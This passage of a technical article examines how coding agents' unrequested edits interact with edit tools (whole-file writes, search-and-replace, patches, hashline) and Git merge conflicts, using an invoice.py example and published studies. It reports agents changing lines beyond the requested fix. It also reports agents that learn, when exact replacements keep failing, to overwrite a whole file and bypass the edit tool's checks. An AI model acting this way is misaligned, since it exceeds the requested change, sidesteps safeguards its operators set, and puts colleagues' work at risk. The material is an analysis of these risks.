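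Zhong and colleagues scored the size of each edit from 0 (the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task) to 1 (the largest). Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the other models' code. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.30 on its own code and between 0.32 and 0.39 on the other models' code. These differences aren't huge, and they come from slightly different sets of functions, because the models didn't all write working versions of the same functions. Olmo3 7B contributed only 68 tasks.

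The result is plausible, since a model that tends to use certain names and patterns has more to change in code that doesn't follow them. If so, two people whose agents take turns on a file could see the same lines change back and forth. But Zhong and colleagues didn't test this kind of repeated editing, and four of their models were much smaller than those behind the leading coding agents. They also compared only model-written code, so their results don't show whether agents edit human-written code more heavily than their own.

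### Formatting changes are barely measured

None of these studies measures how often agents reformat code that they had no reason to touch. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting before they compare two versions of a function. Zhong and colleagues run both versions through Rust's standard formatter and then remove comments and blank lines. They did this to measure changes to the code itself, but it means that a switch from four-space to two-space indentation doesn't appear in their results. RefactoringMiner wouldn't report such a switch either, because it isn't a refactoring. Luo and colleagues' line counts would include it, but their overall ratio doesn't separate it from other changes.

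Goel and colleagues come closest to measuring unrequested formatting changes. On SWE-bench Verified, 5% of the agents' extra edits changed only comments, docstrings (descriptions written inside the code) or formatting, but formatting isn't reported separately. The figure also counts blocks rather than lines, so correcting one space and reindenting 400 consecutive lines each count once. If the reindented lines include the fix, as in the second row of the `invoice.py` table, the whole block counts as needed code and is excluded from the 5%.

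Agents may also make more unrequested changes in other repositories than they do on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark draws on established projects such as Django and Astropy, whose code is probably more consistent than that of many company repositories. An agent has more to tidy up in a file that mixes tabs with spaces or that several people have formatted differently. It may also run a formatter that is installed on a developer's machine but not in the benchmark's test environment.

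No one seems to have published a count of the formatting changes agents make in everyday repositories, but a rough count wouldn't be hard to produce. Git can ignore whitespace when it compares files, so researchers could take a large sample of agents' pull requests and count the changed lines with and without that option. The difference would miss reordered imports, changed quotation marks and statements that a formatter split over several lines. To catch most of those, researchers would have to parse both versions of each file, look for changed lines that leave the program's syntax tree the same, and handle import order separately.

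## Whole-file rewrites and targeted edit tools

A harness can apply a model's changes to a file in several ways, which differ in how many lines can change by accident. In a whole-file write, the model outputs the complete new file and the harness saves it over the old one. In a targeted edit, the model specifies a passage and its replacement, and the harness leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

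Either method can produce the one-line fix to `invoice.py`. If the model reproduces the other five lines exactly, Ana sees the same diff as she would after a targeted edit. The risk is in the copying. Suppose that line 5 also has a comment:

```python
def total(items, rate):
    s = 0
    for i in items[1:]:
        s += i.price
    s = s * (1 + rate)  # tax the sum, not each item
    return s
```

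### Writing the whole file

For a whole-file write, the model outputs all six lines with `[1:]` removed. The edit can't fail to apply, because the harness doesn't have to find anything in the old file. But the harness also can't filter out accidental changes, so if the model leaves out the comment, indents by two spaces or renames `s`, those changes go into the file along with the fix. If a colleague has saved the file since the model read it, the write removes the colleague's edits too.

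Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* that models may write informal placeholders in place of unchanged code. If a harness saves the output literally, a comment such as "rest of the function as before" replaces the code it stands for.

Copying code doesn't have to introduce unrelated changes. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested all wrote out complete functions, but Claude Opus 4.7 stayed much closer to the original than GPT-5.5 did. The choice of model therefore matters a lot even when the editing method is the same. However, these results leave out comments and layout, which are the easiest things to lose without breaking a test.

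An agent may rewrite the same file many times over a long project, so small losses could add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with reversible tasks. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, and then a fresh session merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and source code. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and output the modified files directly.

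After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Python files were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept them essentially intact. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, puts the average loss for Python at less than 1%.

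That's reassuring about what the code does but not about its layout, because the scoring deliberately ignores formatting. A Python file could come back with different indentation and still score well. The results for other documents may also matter to programmers, since repositories contain a lot of text that isn't code. However, the tasks required large transformations, so part of the loss came from making those changes and not from copying lines that should have stayed the same.

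The damage was also uneven. About 80% of it came from round trips in which a document's score fell by at least ten percentage points, while other round trips left the document almost perfect. So someone who checks three rewrites and finds them clean can't be very confident about the fourth. Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

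Laban and colleagues also gave four models a simple harness that could read files, write files and run code. All four did slightly worse with it, including GPT-5.4, which fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. This is weak evidence against targeted edits, because the harness had no dedicated search-and-replace tool and the models often wrote out files by hand instead of changing them with code.

### Quoting the text to replace

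The most common targeted edit is search-and-replace. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, reports that Claude Code and most other coding agents use it. Bölük is a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding agent called oh-my-pi. For the invoice bug, the model sends the harness a file name and two pieces of text:

```
file: invoice.py
old:      for i in items[1:]:
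new:      for i in items:
```

The harness looks for the old text, checks that it occurs exactly once, and swaps in the new text. The comment on line 5 is safe because the model never outputs it.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a particularly strict edit tool. The model must read the whole file during the session before editing it. The tool rejects an edit if the text to be replaced is missing, if that text occurs more than once and the model hasn't asked to replace every occurrence, or if the file has changed on disk since the model read it.

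Even a strict tool doesn't limit how much the model quotes. The model could quote the entire function as the old text and supply the `sum` rewrite as the new text, and the tool would apply it. The model may also need to quote more than the line it wants to change. If another function in `invoice.py` had the same loop, line 3 would match twice, so the model would have to quote neighbouring lines to show which loop it meant. It would then have to retype those lines in the replacement and could change them by accident.

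A tool's instructions can also encourage agents to edit longer passages. *AT-AT* (2026) automatically rewrote tool descriptions to improve agents' results. One resulting description, for the OpenCode agent, recommends "one larger, well-scoped edit over many tiny consecutive edits" to the same region, which probably saves time but puts more lines at risk. The description also favors the edit tool for changes to an existing file and reserves whole-file writes for replacing all of its contents.

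An option to replace every occurrence can cause another kind of accident, because it matches text rather than variables. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists an edit tool with such an option, off by default. Suppose an agent used it to rename the variable `s` to `subtotal` throughout `invoice.py`. This would also change the parameter `items` to `itemsubtotal`. The function would still work, because every use of the parameter inside it would change too, but any colleague's code that calls `total(items=basket, rate=0.2)` would fail.

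### When the tool accepts an inexact match

An edit that requires an exact match fails if the file uses tabs and the model quotes spaces, even though a person can see which line to change. Some tools therefore accept a looser match. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine ways of finding the old text. It starts with an exact match, and later attempts ignore spaces at the ends of lines, treat any run of whitespace as a single space, or ignore indentation.

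This finds the right place more often, but the replacement still comes from the model. Suppose the model quotes lines 2 to 4 with two-space indentation and supplies its fix in the same style. A tool that ignores indentation finds the lines and replaces them. Unless it also adjusts the replacement to fit the file, the result is:

```python
def total(items, rate):
  s = 0
  for i in items:
    s += i.price
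    s = s * (1 + rate)  # tax the sum, not each item
    return s
```

The last two lines weren't edited, but they are now inside the loop. The file is still valid Python, but the function returns after the first item, so the example invoice comes to 12 instead of 72. In JavaScript, the same edit would only leave two styles of indentation in one function.

The same tool can match a passage by its first and last lines and accept a middle that is only roughly similar. If the model left out the comment when it quoted the function, an exact match would fail, and the model would probably read the file again. The looser match lets the edit through, and the edit deletes the comment. It could also delete a line that a colleague had just added.

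It isn't clear how often loose matching helps agents. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin logged 114 successful edits and 20 failed ones by three models. The tool could ignore spaces at the ends of lines and differences in how Unicode represents characters, but no edit succeeded because of either. In about 11 of the failures, the model had quoted text that wasn't in the file. In about eight, it had copied the displayed line numbers into its quotation. Only one failure involved trailing spaces. The sample is small and doesn't test the riskier kinds of matching, but it suggests that strict matching may cause fewer failures than its critics think.

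### Patches and line numbers

A patch looks much like the diffs in the earlier examples. According to Bölük, Codex's `apply_patch` tool uses OpenAI's own version of this format. The unchanged lines in a patch only help locate the edit, so a tool can keep the file's copy of them, even if the model typed them differently, and insert only the added lines. In that respect, a patch protects neighbouring lines better than a search-and-replace edit that quotes a long passage.

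The difficulty is getting models to write patches correctly. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to express the same edits in different formats and tested the results on sets of Python editing tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the average scores were:

| Output format | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Complete code | 57.1% |
| Patch located by line number, no surrounding lines | 14.1% |
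| Patch located by line number, three surrounding lines | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 37.7% |
| Patch located by its text, at least three surrounding lines | 54.4% |

Patches that relied on line numbers did badly because models often got the numbers wrong. Cheng and colleagues' program used the numbers without checking the surrounding text, so almost every patch applied, but a linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes in code) found a lot of damage. In `invoice.py`, a patch with line 4 instead of line 3 would delete `s += i.price` and leave two `for` lines in a row. A tool that checks the surrounding lines first would reject that patch.

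A patch's layout also affects the score. The version in the last row of the table gives a passage and its replacement. The score fell from 54.4% to 45.1% when the model instead had to mix unchanged lines with lines marked by plus and minus signs, the layout that best protects neighbouring lines. Larger models can also have difficulty producing patches. Bölük found that 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed in OpenAI's format, which he assumes OpenAI tunes its own coding models to produce.

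### Line numbers with a check attached

Bölük's alternative, which he calls "hashline", adds a short tag to each line when the model reads a file. The harness calculates the tag from the line's contents (a hash). With made-up tags, the model might see:

```
2:b0|    s = 0
3:7e|    for i in items[1:]:
4:19|        s += i.price
```

To fix the bug, the model sends the harness an edit that replaces line `3:7e` with `    for i in items:`. The model doesn't have to quote the old line, so it can't misquote it. If somebody has changed line 3 in the meantime, the tag will almost certainly no longer match, and the harness will reject the edit. But two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 tags, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old tag by chance.

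Hashline protects everything outside the lines the model names, but the model can name a range. To replace lines 2 to 6, the model gives two tags, whereas search-and-replace would require it to quote all five lines first. A model inclined to rewrite a function could therefore do so with less output. Nobody appears to have tested whether models use ranges this way.

Bölük compared hashline with search-and-replace and OpenAI's patch format using 16 models. He took files from React, a JavaScript library, and introduced small bugs such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. Each model got a plain description of the bug and three attempts at each of 180 tasks. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat search-and-replace for most of them. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% with the patch format to 68.3% with hashline, mainly because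 so many of its patches had failed to apply. Bölük designed hashline himself, so independent tests are especially important.

nwyin ran one, with three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages. Hashline did worse than search-and-replace for all three models on Python. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 70% of the Python tasks with hashline and 95% with search-and-replace. On TypeScript and Rust, hashline was better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and equal in one. One task is worth five percentage points at this scale, and the hashline figures came from earlier runs, so the comparison is rough. It does make a general advantage for hashline look doubtful. nwyin's explanation for Python is that its indentation affects meaning, which would fit a format where the model types a new line without first copying the old one.

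### Asking a second model to make the edit

The main model can also describe a change and leave the exact text to another model. It might write, "In `total`, loop over all the items instead of skipping the first," and the second model would read the file and produce the edit. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, introduced a version of this in 2024, after its developer found that some models were good at describing a fix but bad at formatting the edit. Bölük says that Cursor, a commercial code editor, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to merge draft edits into files.

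*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 did the main work, and the smaller GPT-5-mini turned its instructions into edits. The share of edits without formatting errors rose from 93.4% to 96.1%, and the share of issues solved from 69.9% to 71.3%. Adding another small model, which picked out the relevant parts of each file for GPT-5 to read, raised these to 96.9% and 72.0%.

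The arrangement helped other models much more with formatting. On the first 100 tasks, the share of Kimi K2's edits without formatting errors rose from 75.6% to 93.9% with both helpers.

A second model that applies the edits can also introduce unrelated changes. The main model's planned change may be a single line, but the editing model has its own tendencies and less information about the task. A vague instruction such as "fix the loop" leaves the extent of the rewrite up to the editing model. In SWE-Edit, the tool's description calls for specific instructions, and the main model receives the changed regions afterwards, so it can at least detect a problem.

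Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose between search-and-replace and a whole-file rewrite for each edit. Compared with a version they trained to use only search-and-replace, it solved 69.9% of the issues instead of 69.4% and reduced the main model's costs by about 12%. The training reward compared the model's output with the correct file after removing comments and standardizing whitespace. The reward would stay the same if the model deleted the comment on line 5 or reindented the function, so this training gives a model no incentive to preserve either.

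### Editing by blocks of code

Cheng and colleagues thought that models found patches hard partly because patches cut code at arbitrary lines. They designed two formats that use the program's syntax tree to choose more natural boundaries. In BlockDiff, the model replaces the smallest complete block around the change, such as a loop or an `if` statement. For the invoice bug, that's the loop on lines 3 and 4. In FuncDiff, it replaces the whole function. If the same block appears more than once in the file, the format adds neighbouring code until the passage is unique.

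With the 7-billion-parameter model, BlockDiff averaged 56.0% and FuncDiff 57.3%, compared with 57.1% for complete code. Rewriting a coherent piece of code seems easier for models than rewriting a few isolated lines. But FuncDiff requires the model to retype all of `total`, including the comment and the line Ana is editing, to remove four characters. A copying error could change any part of that function, though other functions in the file are safe. BlockDiff puts only one extra line at risk here, so it looks like the better compromise when other people are editing nearby code, despite its slightly lower score.

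The syntax tree only determines which lines the model has to output. Applying the edit is ordinary text replacement, so comments and spacing outside the block stay unchanged. Cheng and colleagues chose this approach because tools that describe edits purely as changes to a syntax tree typically discard spacing and sometimes comments.

### After an edit fails

A failed targeted edit leaves the file unchanged, which is good for everyone else working on it. The agent can then reread the file and correct the text it quoted, or switch to a method that doesn't require a matching quotation.

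There is evidence that some agents learn to do the latter. *Complementary RL* (2026) trains agents partly by distilling written advice from their earlier attempts. The advice from software tasks begins with a sensible step, which is to copy the exact text from the file, including its whitespace. If precise replacement keeps failing, however, the next step is to build a corrected copy in a temporary file and replace the original with it. This puts the entire file at risk instead of one line, and bypasses the edit tool's checks.

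A single tool can also handle both whole-file rewrites and targeted edits. In SWE-Edit's format, leaving the search text empty replaces the whole file, so a model that omits the search text by accident would overwrite the file with whatever it meant to insert.

A strict edit tool makes each successful edit safer, but if it rejects too many edits, agents may write whole files more often. Rejection rates vary enough between models for this to matter. With the standard search-and-replace tool in Zhang and colleagues' tests, about 7% of GPT-5's edits failed, compared with about 24% of Kimi K2's. Neither Zhang and colleagues' nor Bölük's headline results show how many failed edits led to whole-file writes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

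### What the benchmarks count

Most of these comparisons measure whether the agent finished the task, whether its edit applied and how many tokens it used. Cheng and colleagues also ran a linter on the edited code. A lost comment or a reindented function usually wouldn't affect any of these measures. Cheng and colleagues formatted their Python training examples with Black, a standard formatter, to keep layout changes out of the data.

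Bölük's benchmark comes closest to measuring accidental changes, because it compares the finished file with the original from before he planted the bug. It does so both before and after formatting. If an agent fixed the bug but dropped a comment, the files would differ. But the benchmark would count that result together with bugs the agent never fixed and bugs it fixed correctly in another way. So the published success rates can't show which edit tool best preserves untouched lines.

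Other researchers do count unwanted changes, but to answer different questions. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) gives models structured records, such as invoices and project schedules, and counts unnecessary edits separately from missing or wrong ones. *LintEval* (2026) scores fixes for linter warnings partly on how small the edit is.

In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 tasks from real commits in which the developer only deleted code. They gave models the full file and counted an edit as a failure if it left some of that code in place, deleted too much or added anything. Even when they specified exactly what to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly by deleting too much or adding code. Telling a model which lines to change is evidently a weaker safeguard than giving it a tool that cannot change other lines.

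The argument for targeted edits currently depends more on how the tools work than on measured results. An exact edit, applied correctly, cannot change a line that the model didn't specify. Nobody has shown how many accidental changes this prevents in ordinary use, and the number may be small for a model that copies code accurately.

### When to write the whole file

A whole-file write is the obvious choice for a new file, since there is nothing to preserve. It also makes sense when nearly every line has to change, as when a developer asks an agent to convert a configuration file to another format. Dozens of separate replacements would leave few lines untouched anyway, and some of them might fail partway through the conversion.

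Rewriting the whole file can also use less text when the file is short. A search-and-replace edit includes both the old passage and the new one, so replacing all of `total` with FuncDiff takes about twice as much text as writing out the six-line file. In Cheng and colleagues' main training set, which consists mostly of short pieces of code, the complete code was shorter at least three quarters of the time. Bölük quotes Cursor as saying it found that complete rewrites work better than Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines.

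The tradeoff between rewriting a whole file and making targeted edits changes as files grow. On tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, Cheng and colleagues' model used 26% fewer tokens when it could choose between FuncDiff and complete code than when it always wrote complete code, and it solved about as many tasks. The model had been trained to choose the shorter format. GPT-5, given a description and one example, picked the shorter of BlockDiff and complete code only 57% of the time.

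Token counts don't measure the effect on colleagues, however. A 300-line file may be short enough to write out in full, but if three people have unfinished work in it, an accidental change could affect a line one of them is editing. For a one-line fix in that file, a targeted edit with a short, exact quotation is the better choice even if it takes two attempts. If the quotation keeps failing to match, the agent should read the file again before trying a larger edit, because it may have remembered the text incorrectly or a colleague may have just changed it.

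## How unrelated changes cause merge conflicts

An agent on its own branch can't overwrite Ana's edit, whichever edit tool it uses. Git combines the two versions of `invoice.py` later, when somebody merges the branches. It compares them line by line, so it treats a line that the agent only reindented as changed, just like the line the agent corrected.

### A three-way merge, step by step

Git merges the file by comparing each branch's version with the merge base, which is the version in the nearest commit that both branches descend from. Here the merge base is the original `invoice.py`, with `items[1:]` on line 3 and `return s` on line 6.

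Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, divide a merge into two phases. In the alignment phase, a diff program compares the base with each branch to find the lines that all three versions share. Whatever lies between those shared lines is a changed region. In the resolution phase, the merge tool applies the same rules to every region:

- If only one branch changed the region, use that branch's version.
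- If both branches changed it in the same way, use the version they agree on.
- If both branches changed it differently, report a conflict.

With the one-line fix, the phases give this result:

| Lines in the base | Agent's branch | Ana's branch | Merged file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | unchanged | unchanged | as in the base |
| 3 | `[1:]` removed | unchanged | agent's line |
| 4–5 | unchanged | unchanged | as in the base |
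| 6 | unchanged | `round` added | Ana's line |

The merged function adds up all the items and rounds the total, and nobody had to do anything.

The rewrite with `sum` replaces lines 2 to 6 with two new lines. Only line 1 is now the same in all three versions, so everything below it forms a single region. Both branches changed that region, and they changed it differently. If Ana is merging the agent's branch (called `agent-fix` here) into her own, Git stops and leaves this in her file:

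```
def total(items, rate):
<<<<<<< HEAD
    s = 0
    for i in items[1:]:
        s += i.price
    s = s * (1 + rate)
    return round(s, 2)
=======
  subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
  return subtotal * (1 + rate)
>>>>>>> agent-fix
```

Ana's version is above the row of equals signs and the agent's is below it. Git's manual notes that this default layout leaves out the original text, so Ana sees five lines on her side with no sign that she changed only the last one. A setting called `diff3` adds the original between the two versions, which makes it easier to see what she changed.

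Neither version is right on its own, because Ana's still has the bug and the agent's doesn't round. Git also has an option that resolves every conflicting region in favour of the current branch. If Ana used it, she would get a clean merge, but the bug would be back.

If the agent puts the fix and the tidying in separate commits on the same branch, they are easier to review, but she still gets the same merge conflict. Git's *Merge Strategies* explains that a merge considers only the latest commit on each branch and the merge base, not the commits in between. The agent can therefore still prevent the conflict by undoing the tidying in a later commit before the merge.

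### How far apart two edits need to be

Git needs at least one untouched line between the one-line fix and Ana's edit to merge them cleanly, and here there are two. If the changes are on adjacent lines, Git reports a conflict even though the two sides changed different lines. Suppose the agent fixed line 3 and also added the comment `# apply tax` to the end of line 5. Ana's change is on line 6, so she gets a conflict over a comment that nobody requested.

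Merge tools can report a conflict when two people change adjacent lines, even if the changes are unrelated. Schesch and colleagues found that people who discuss this behaviour treat it as a deliberate precaution, but the researchers trace it to the alignment phase of the merge. That phase needs a line between the two changes that appears in all three versions of the file, and adjacent lines have no line between them. In an earlier study they cite, programmers resolved between 24% and 85% of adjacent-line conflicts by keeping both changes, so an automatic merge would often have been right.

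Schesch and colleagues built a tool that merges edits to adjacent lines, to test whether Git should do the same. They ran projects' tests after each merge and counted a merge as incorrect if it finished without a conflict but the code failed to compile or pass the tests. The tool saved developers effort only if an incorrect merge takes less than about six times as much effort to deal with as a conflict. Nobody has measured the effort an incorrect merge takes, but Schesch and colleagues expect it to be much higher than for a conflict, because a developer first has to find out what went wrong. Git's current behaviour is therefore defensible, but it makes every unrelated change also conflict with other people's edits to the lines directly above and below it.

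A single untouched line between two edits isn't always enough to prevent a conflict either. In *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, Khanna, Kunal and Pierce studied an older merge program that aligns files in much the same way. They proved that a merge has no conflicts if one person edits only above an untouched stretch of the file, the other only below it, and the stretch contains a line that occurs exactly once in each of the three versions. In `invoice.py`, `s += i.price` is such a line.

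Without a unique line, two edits can conflict however far apart they are. In Khanna and colleagues' counterexample, a file repeats the same two lines many times. One person adds a copy of the pair at the top, and another replaces the last pair. Since the copies are identical, the diff program may match them from the top down and mark the bottom pair as the new one. Both changes then appear to be in the same place.

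The guarantee also fails when each person edits several places, even if the two people's edits don't overlap and a unique, unchanged line separates each edit from the next. An agent that tidies a file can easily create this pattern by making changes both above and below Ana's. Such conflicts are probably rare in ordinary source code, which has plenty of distinctive lines. If Ana and the agent each make only one small edit, they stay within the case that Khanna and colleagues proved safe.

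### The chance of an overlap

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the number of changed lines. It is only an illustration, and its assumptions are unrealistic. Suppose that a file has *n* lines, the agent changes *m* of them, and a colleague changes *k* lines chosen at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* lines out of *n*, and C(*n* − *m*, *k*) of those avoid every line that the agent changed. So:

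```
chance of overlap = 1 - C(n - m, k) / C(n, k)
```

For a file of 200 lines, this gives:

| Lines the agent changes | Colleague changes 3 lines | Colleague changes 12 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 7% | 27% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% |
| 50 | 58% | 97% |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% |

If the job needs one changed line and the agent changes 20, the 19 extra lines raise the chance of an overlap with a colleague's three lines from 1.5% to 27%.

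The formula leaves out conflicts between changes to adjacent lines, which matter most when the agent's change is small. If the agent changes one line in the middle of the file, an edit to that line or either of its neighbors will conflict, so the chance of a conflict rises from 1.5% to about 4.5%. If it changes a hundred consecutive lines, edits to at most 102 lines will conflict, and the chance is still about 88%. But if it changes every second line, perhaps by renaming a variable that appears throughout the file, a conflict is certain because every line is either changed or next to a changed one.

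People tend to change lines that are close together. If the colleague's three lines are consecutive and the agent rewrites the first half of the file, the chance of a conflict is about 51%, compared with 88% if the lines are placed at random. This is because consecutive lines are in effect one edit, which is either in the rewritten half or outside it.

Clustering can also raise the risk, since different people often work on the same piece of code at the same time. A function with a bug may also need a new feature, as with the skipped item and the rounding. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) cites an analysis of 123 Java projects in which most conflicts were inside methods that both sides had edited. The model would then understate the risk for a small fix too, because the fix is where a colleague is most likely to be working.

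Some evidence suggests that small edits to the same file seldom collide. *An Analysis of Merge Conflicts and Resolutions in Git-based Open Source Projects* (Nguyen and Ignat, 2018) describes an earlier study of twelve years of changes to part of a large system at Lucent Technologies. Different developers changed the same file within a day of each other in 12.5% of changes, and 3% of those changes overlapped. Some of those changes weren't made in parallel, so the 3% isn't quite a conflict rate.

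### What Git's whitespace options absorb

Git can ignore some whitespace changes during a merge, but only if someone turns on an option to do so. `ignore-space-at-eol` ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and `ignore-cr-at-eol` ignores the carriage return that Windows puts there. `ignore-space-change` also treats any run of spaces or tabs as equal to any other, and `ignore-all-space` ignores spaces and tabs altogether.

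Even the broadest options still compare files line by line, which limits what they can absorb:

| Unrelated change | Absorbed by `ignore-space-change`? |
| --- | --- |
| Four-space indentation switched to two | Yes |
| Spaces removed from the ends of lines | Yes |
| A long statement split over several lines | No |
| Single quotes changed to double quotes | No |
| Imports put in a different order | No |
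| A line both reindented and edited | No |

The last row can cause trouble even when the merge succeeds. Suppose the agent removes `[1:]` and switches the function to two-space indentation, and Ana merges that branch into hers with `ignore-space-change` on. Git treats lines 2, 4, 5 and 6 as unchanged on the agent's side and keeps Ana's text. Line 3 has a real change as well as a new indentation, so Git takes the agent's version of it, spaces included:

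```python
def total(items, rate):
    s = 0
  for i in items:
        s += i.price
    s = s * (1 + rate)
    return round(s, 2)
```

The merge produces no conflict, but Python can't load the file because line 3's indentation doesn't match any surrounding block. In JavaScript, the same merge would leave one badly indented line in a working function.

The result is worse when the indentation change is the fix. Suppose line 5 was inside the loop by mistake, so that the function applied the tax after every item, and the agent's only change was to move the line four spaces to the left. With the option on, the merge ignores that change and keeps Ana's version of the line, so it succeeds but leaves the bug in place.

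Schesch and colleagues attribute about one conflict in eight to whitespace alone, so ignoring whitespace could save people some work. But both examples show that a merge can succeed this way and still produce broken code. The option therefore makes more sense for a single merge than for every merge, specifically when Ana knows that the agent reindented the file and she can run the tests afterwards. Tools that merge by syntax can handle more kinds of layout change than Git can.

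### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge made the largest count of merge conflicts in pull requests by coding agents. From 932,791 such pull requests on GitHub, they kept those that were still open or had been closed without merging. For each one, they ran Git's merge command on the proposed changes and the target branch. For closed pull requests, they used the target branch as it stood at the time of closing. They managed to simulate 107,026 merges, of which 29,609 (27.67%) ended in a textual conflict.

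The rate for OpenAI Codex was about twice the rate for Copilot:

| Agent | Merges simulated | Share in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |

Codex accounts for 69% of the merges, so it largely determines the overall rate, which would be 18.4% without it. The Claude Code rate is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 29%.

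These differences don't show that one agent edits more carefully than another. People may use the agents for different kinds of work, or in busier or quieter repositories. They may also leave some agents' pull requests open longer, which allows more time for conflicting changes to be merged.

The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files, but a minority of very large conflicts raised the means to 4.36 files, 11.36 separate conflict regions and 540 lines between the conflict markers. Ogenrwot and Businge mention a contributor who abandoned a pull request to OpenAI's Codex repository because they couldn't resolve the conflict. That seems to be unusual, though, since Ogenrwot and Businge also cite a study in which conflicts accounted for only a little over 1% of rejected agent pull requests.

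Pull request size is the closest the data come to testing whether extra changes matter. Ogenrwot and Businge measured size as the number of lines inserted plus the number deleted, and sorted the pull requests into ten groups by size. By this count, the one-line fix to `invoice.py` has a size of 2 and the rewrite with `sum` has a size of 7. About 10% of pull requests conflicted in the group with a median size of 2, nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25, and 32% to 33% in the groups with medians between 46 and 185. The rate fell slightly for larger pull requests.

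The conflict rate rises steeply among small pull requests, as the overlap model predicts, but it then levels off at a third, which the model doesn't predict. This is probably because many pull requests touch only files that nobody else is changing, so they can't conflict whatever their size. Very large pull requests may also consist mostly of new files, which have no existing lines to overlap with.

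A 10% conflict rate is high for pull requests that change only a line or two. Some of those that conflicted had probably been open for a long time, or changed a line that many people edit, such as a version number.

Ogenrwot and Businge left every merged pull request out of the sample because the final merge commit doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolved along the way. Some pull requests may have stayed unmerged because they conflicted, which would push the rate up, but the count also misses conflicts that people fixed before merging. So 27.67% isn't the chance that an agent's next pull request will conflict, which could be much lower.

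### Conflicts between two open pull requests

A pull request that merges cleanly today may conflict tomorrow, after somebody merges another one. Xu and colleagues measured this risk by merging pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time. They found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with another agent-written one, or 93.3% if each open period is extended by a day at both ends.

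Overlapping pull requests were concentrated in a few repositories. Only 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories ever had two agent-written pull requests open at once, and ten repositories accounted for 91.4% of all such pairs. To keep those ten from dominating the result, Xu and colleagues took one pair per repository and tried to merge it. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs written by the same agent and 41.7% of the 115 pairs written by two different agents.

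The gap is too big to be an accident of sampling, since the 95% confidence intervals are 16.8% to 23.2% and 33.1% to 50.9%. The data don't show that different models restyling each other's code caused it, though that would fit Zhong and colleagues' finding that models tend to make smaller edits to their own code. Only 122 repositories had overlapping pull requests from different agents, and they may be unusual in other ways. For example, a developer might give the same issue to two agents to compare their answers, which would naturally touch the same lines.

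Pairs from different agents also make up only 0.5% of the total. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and mixing agents may have become more common since then. The 19.8% figure was the relevant one for most teams in that period.

Xu and colleagues also recorded the type of each conflict Git reported. In 57.6% of cases, both sides had changed the same part of a file, as happens to Ana. In another 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. In most of the rest, one side had deleted a file that the other had modified. So more than 40% of these conflicts have little to do with reindented lines or renamed variables inside a file.

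Source code made up 84.4% of the files with conflicts. Dependency lists and lockfiles, which record the exact versions of the libraries a project uses, made up only 3.9%, but 19.2% of the conflicting pairs included at least one such file. Neither study tested for merges that succeed as text but then fail to build.

### How often people's changes conflict

Conflict rates for human developers vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. Nguyen and Ignat cite two studies of open-source projects using Git, in which an average of 16% of merges conflicted. It Will Never Work in Theory's *On the Nature of Merge Conflicts* (2021) presents a study of 2,731 Java projects. The study's summary cites reports that 10% to 20% of merge attempts result in conflicts.

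Other researchers count files instead of merges, and only those files that two people changed in parallel. In an earlier study of four projects that used CVS, an older version-control system, between 23% and 47% of such files had conflicts that a person needed to resolve. Nguyen and Ignat replayed the merges in four Git projects and found an even wider range:

| Project | Updates made in parallel with another update to the same file | Share of those in conflict | Share of all updates in conflict |
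| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | 10.99% | 4.86% | 0.53% |
| Ruby on Rails | 4.04% | 16.26% | 0.66% |
| IkiWiki | 1.08% | 50.50% | 0.55% |
| Samba | 0.68% | 87.84% | 0.60% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Samba's conflict rate among parallel updates is 18 times the Linux kernel's, but the two projects have almost the same rate across all updates. Samba's 0.60% could be used to argue that developers rarely get in each other's way, and its 88% to argue the opposite.

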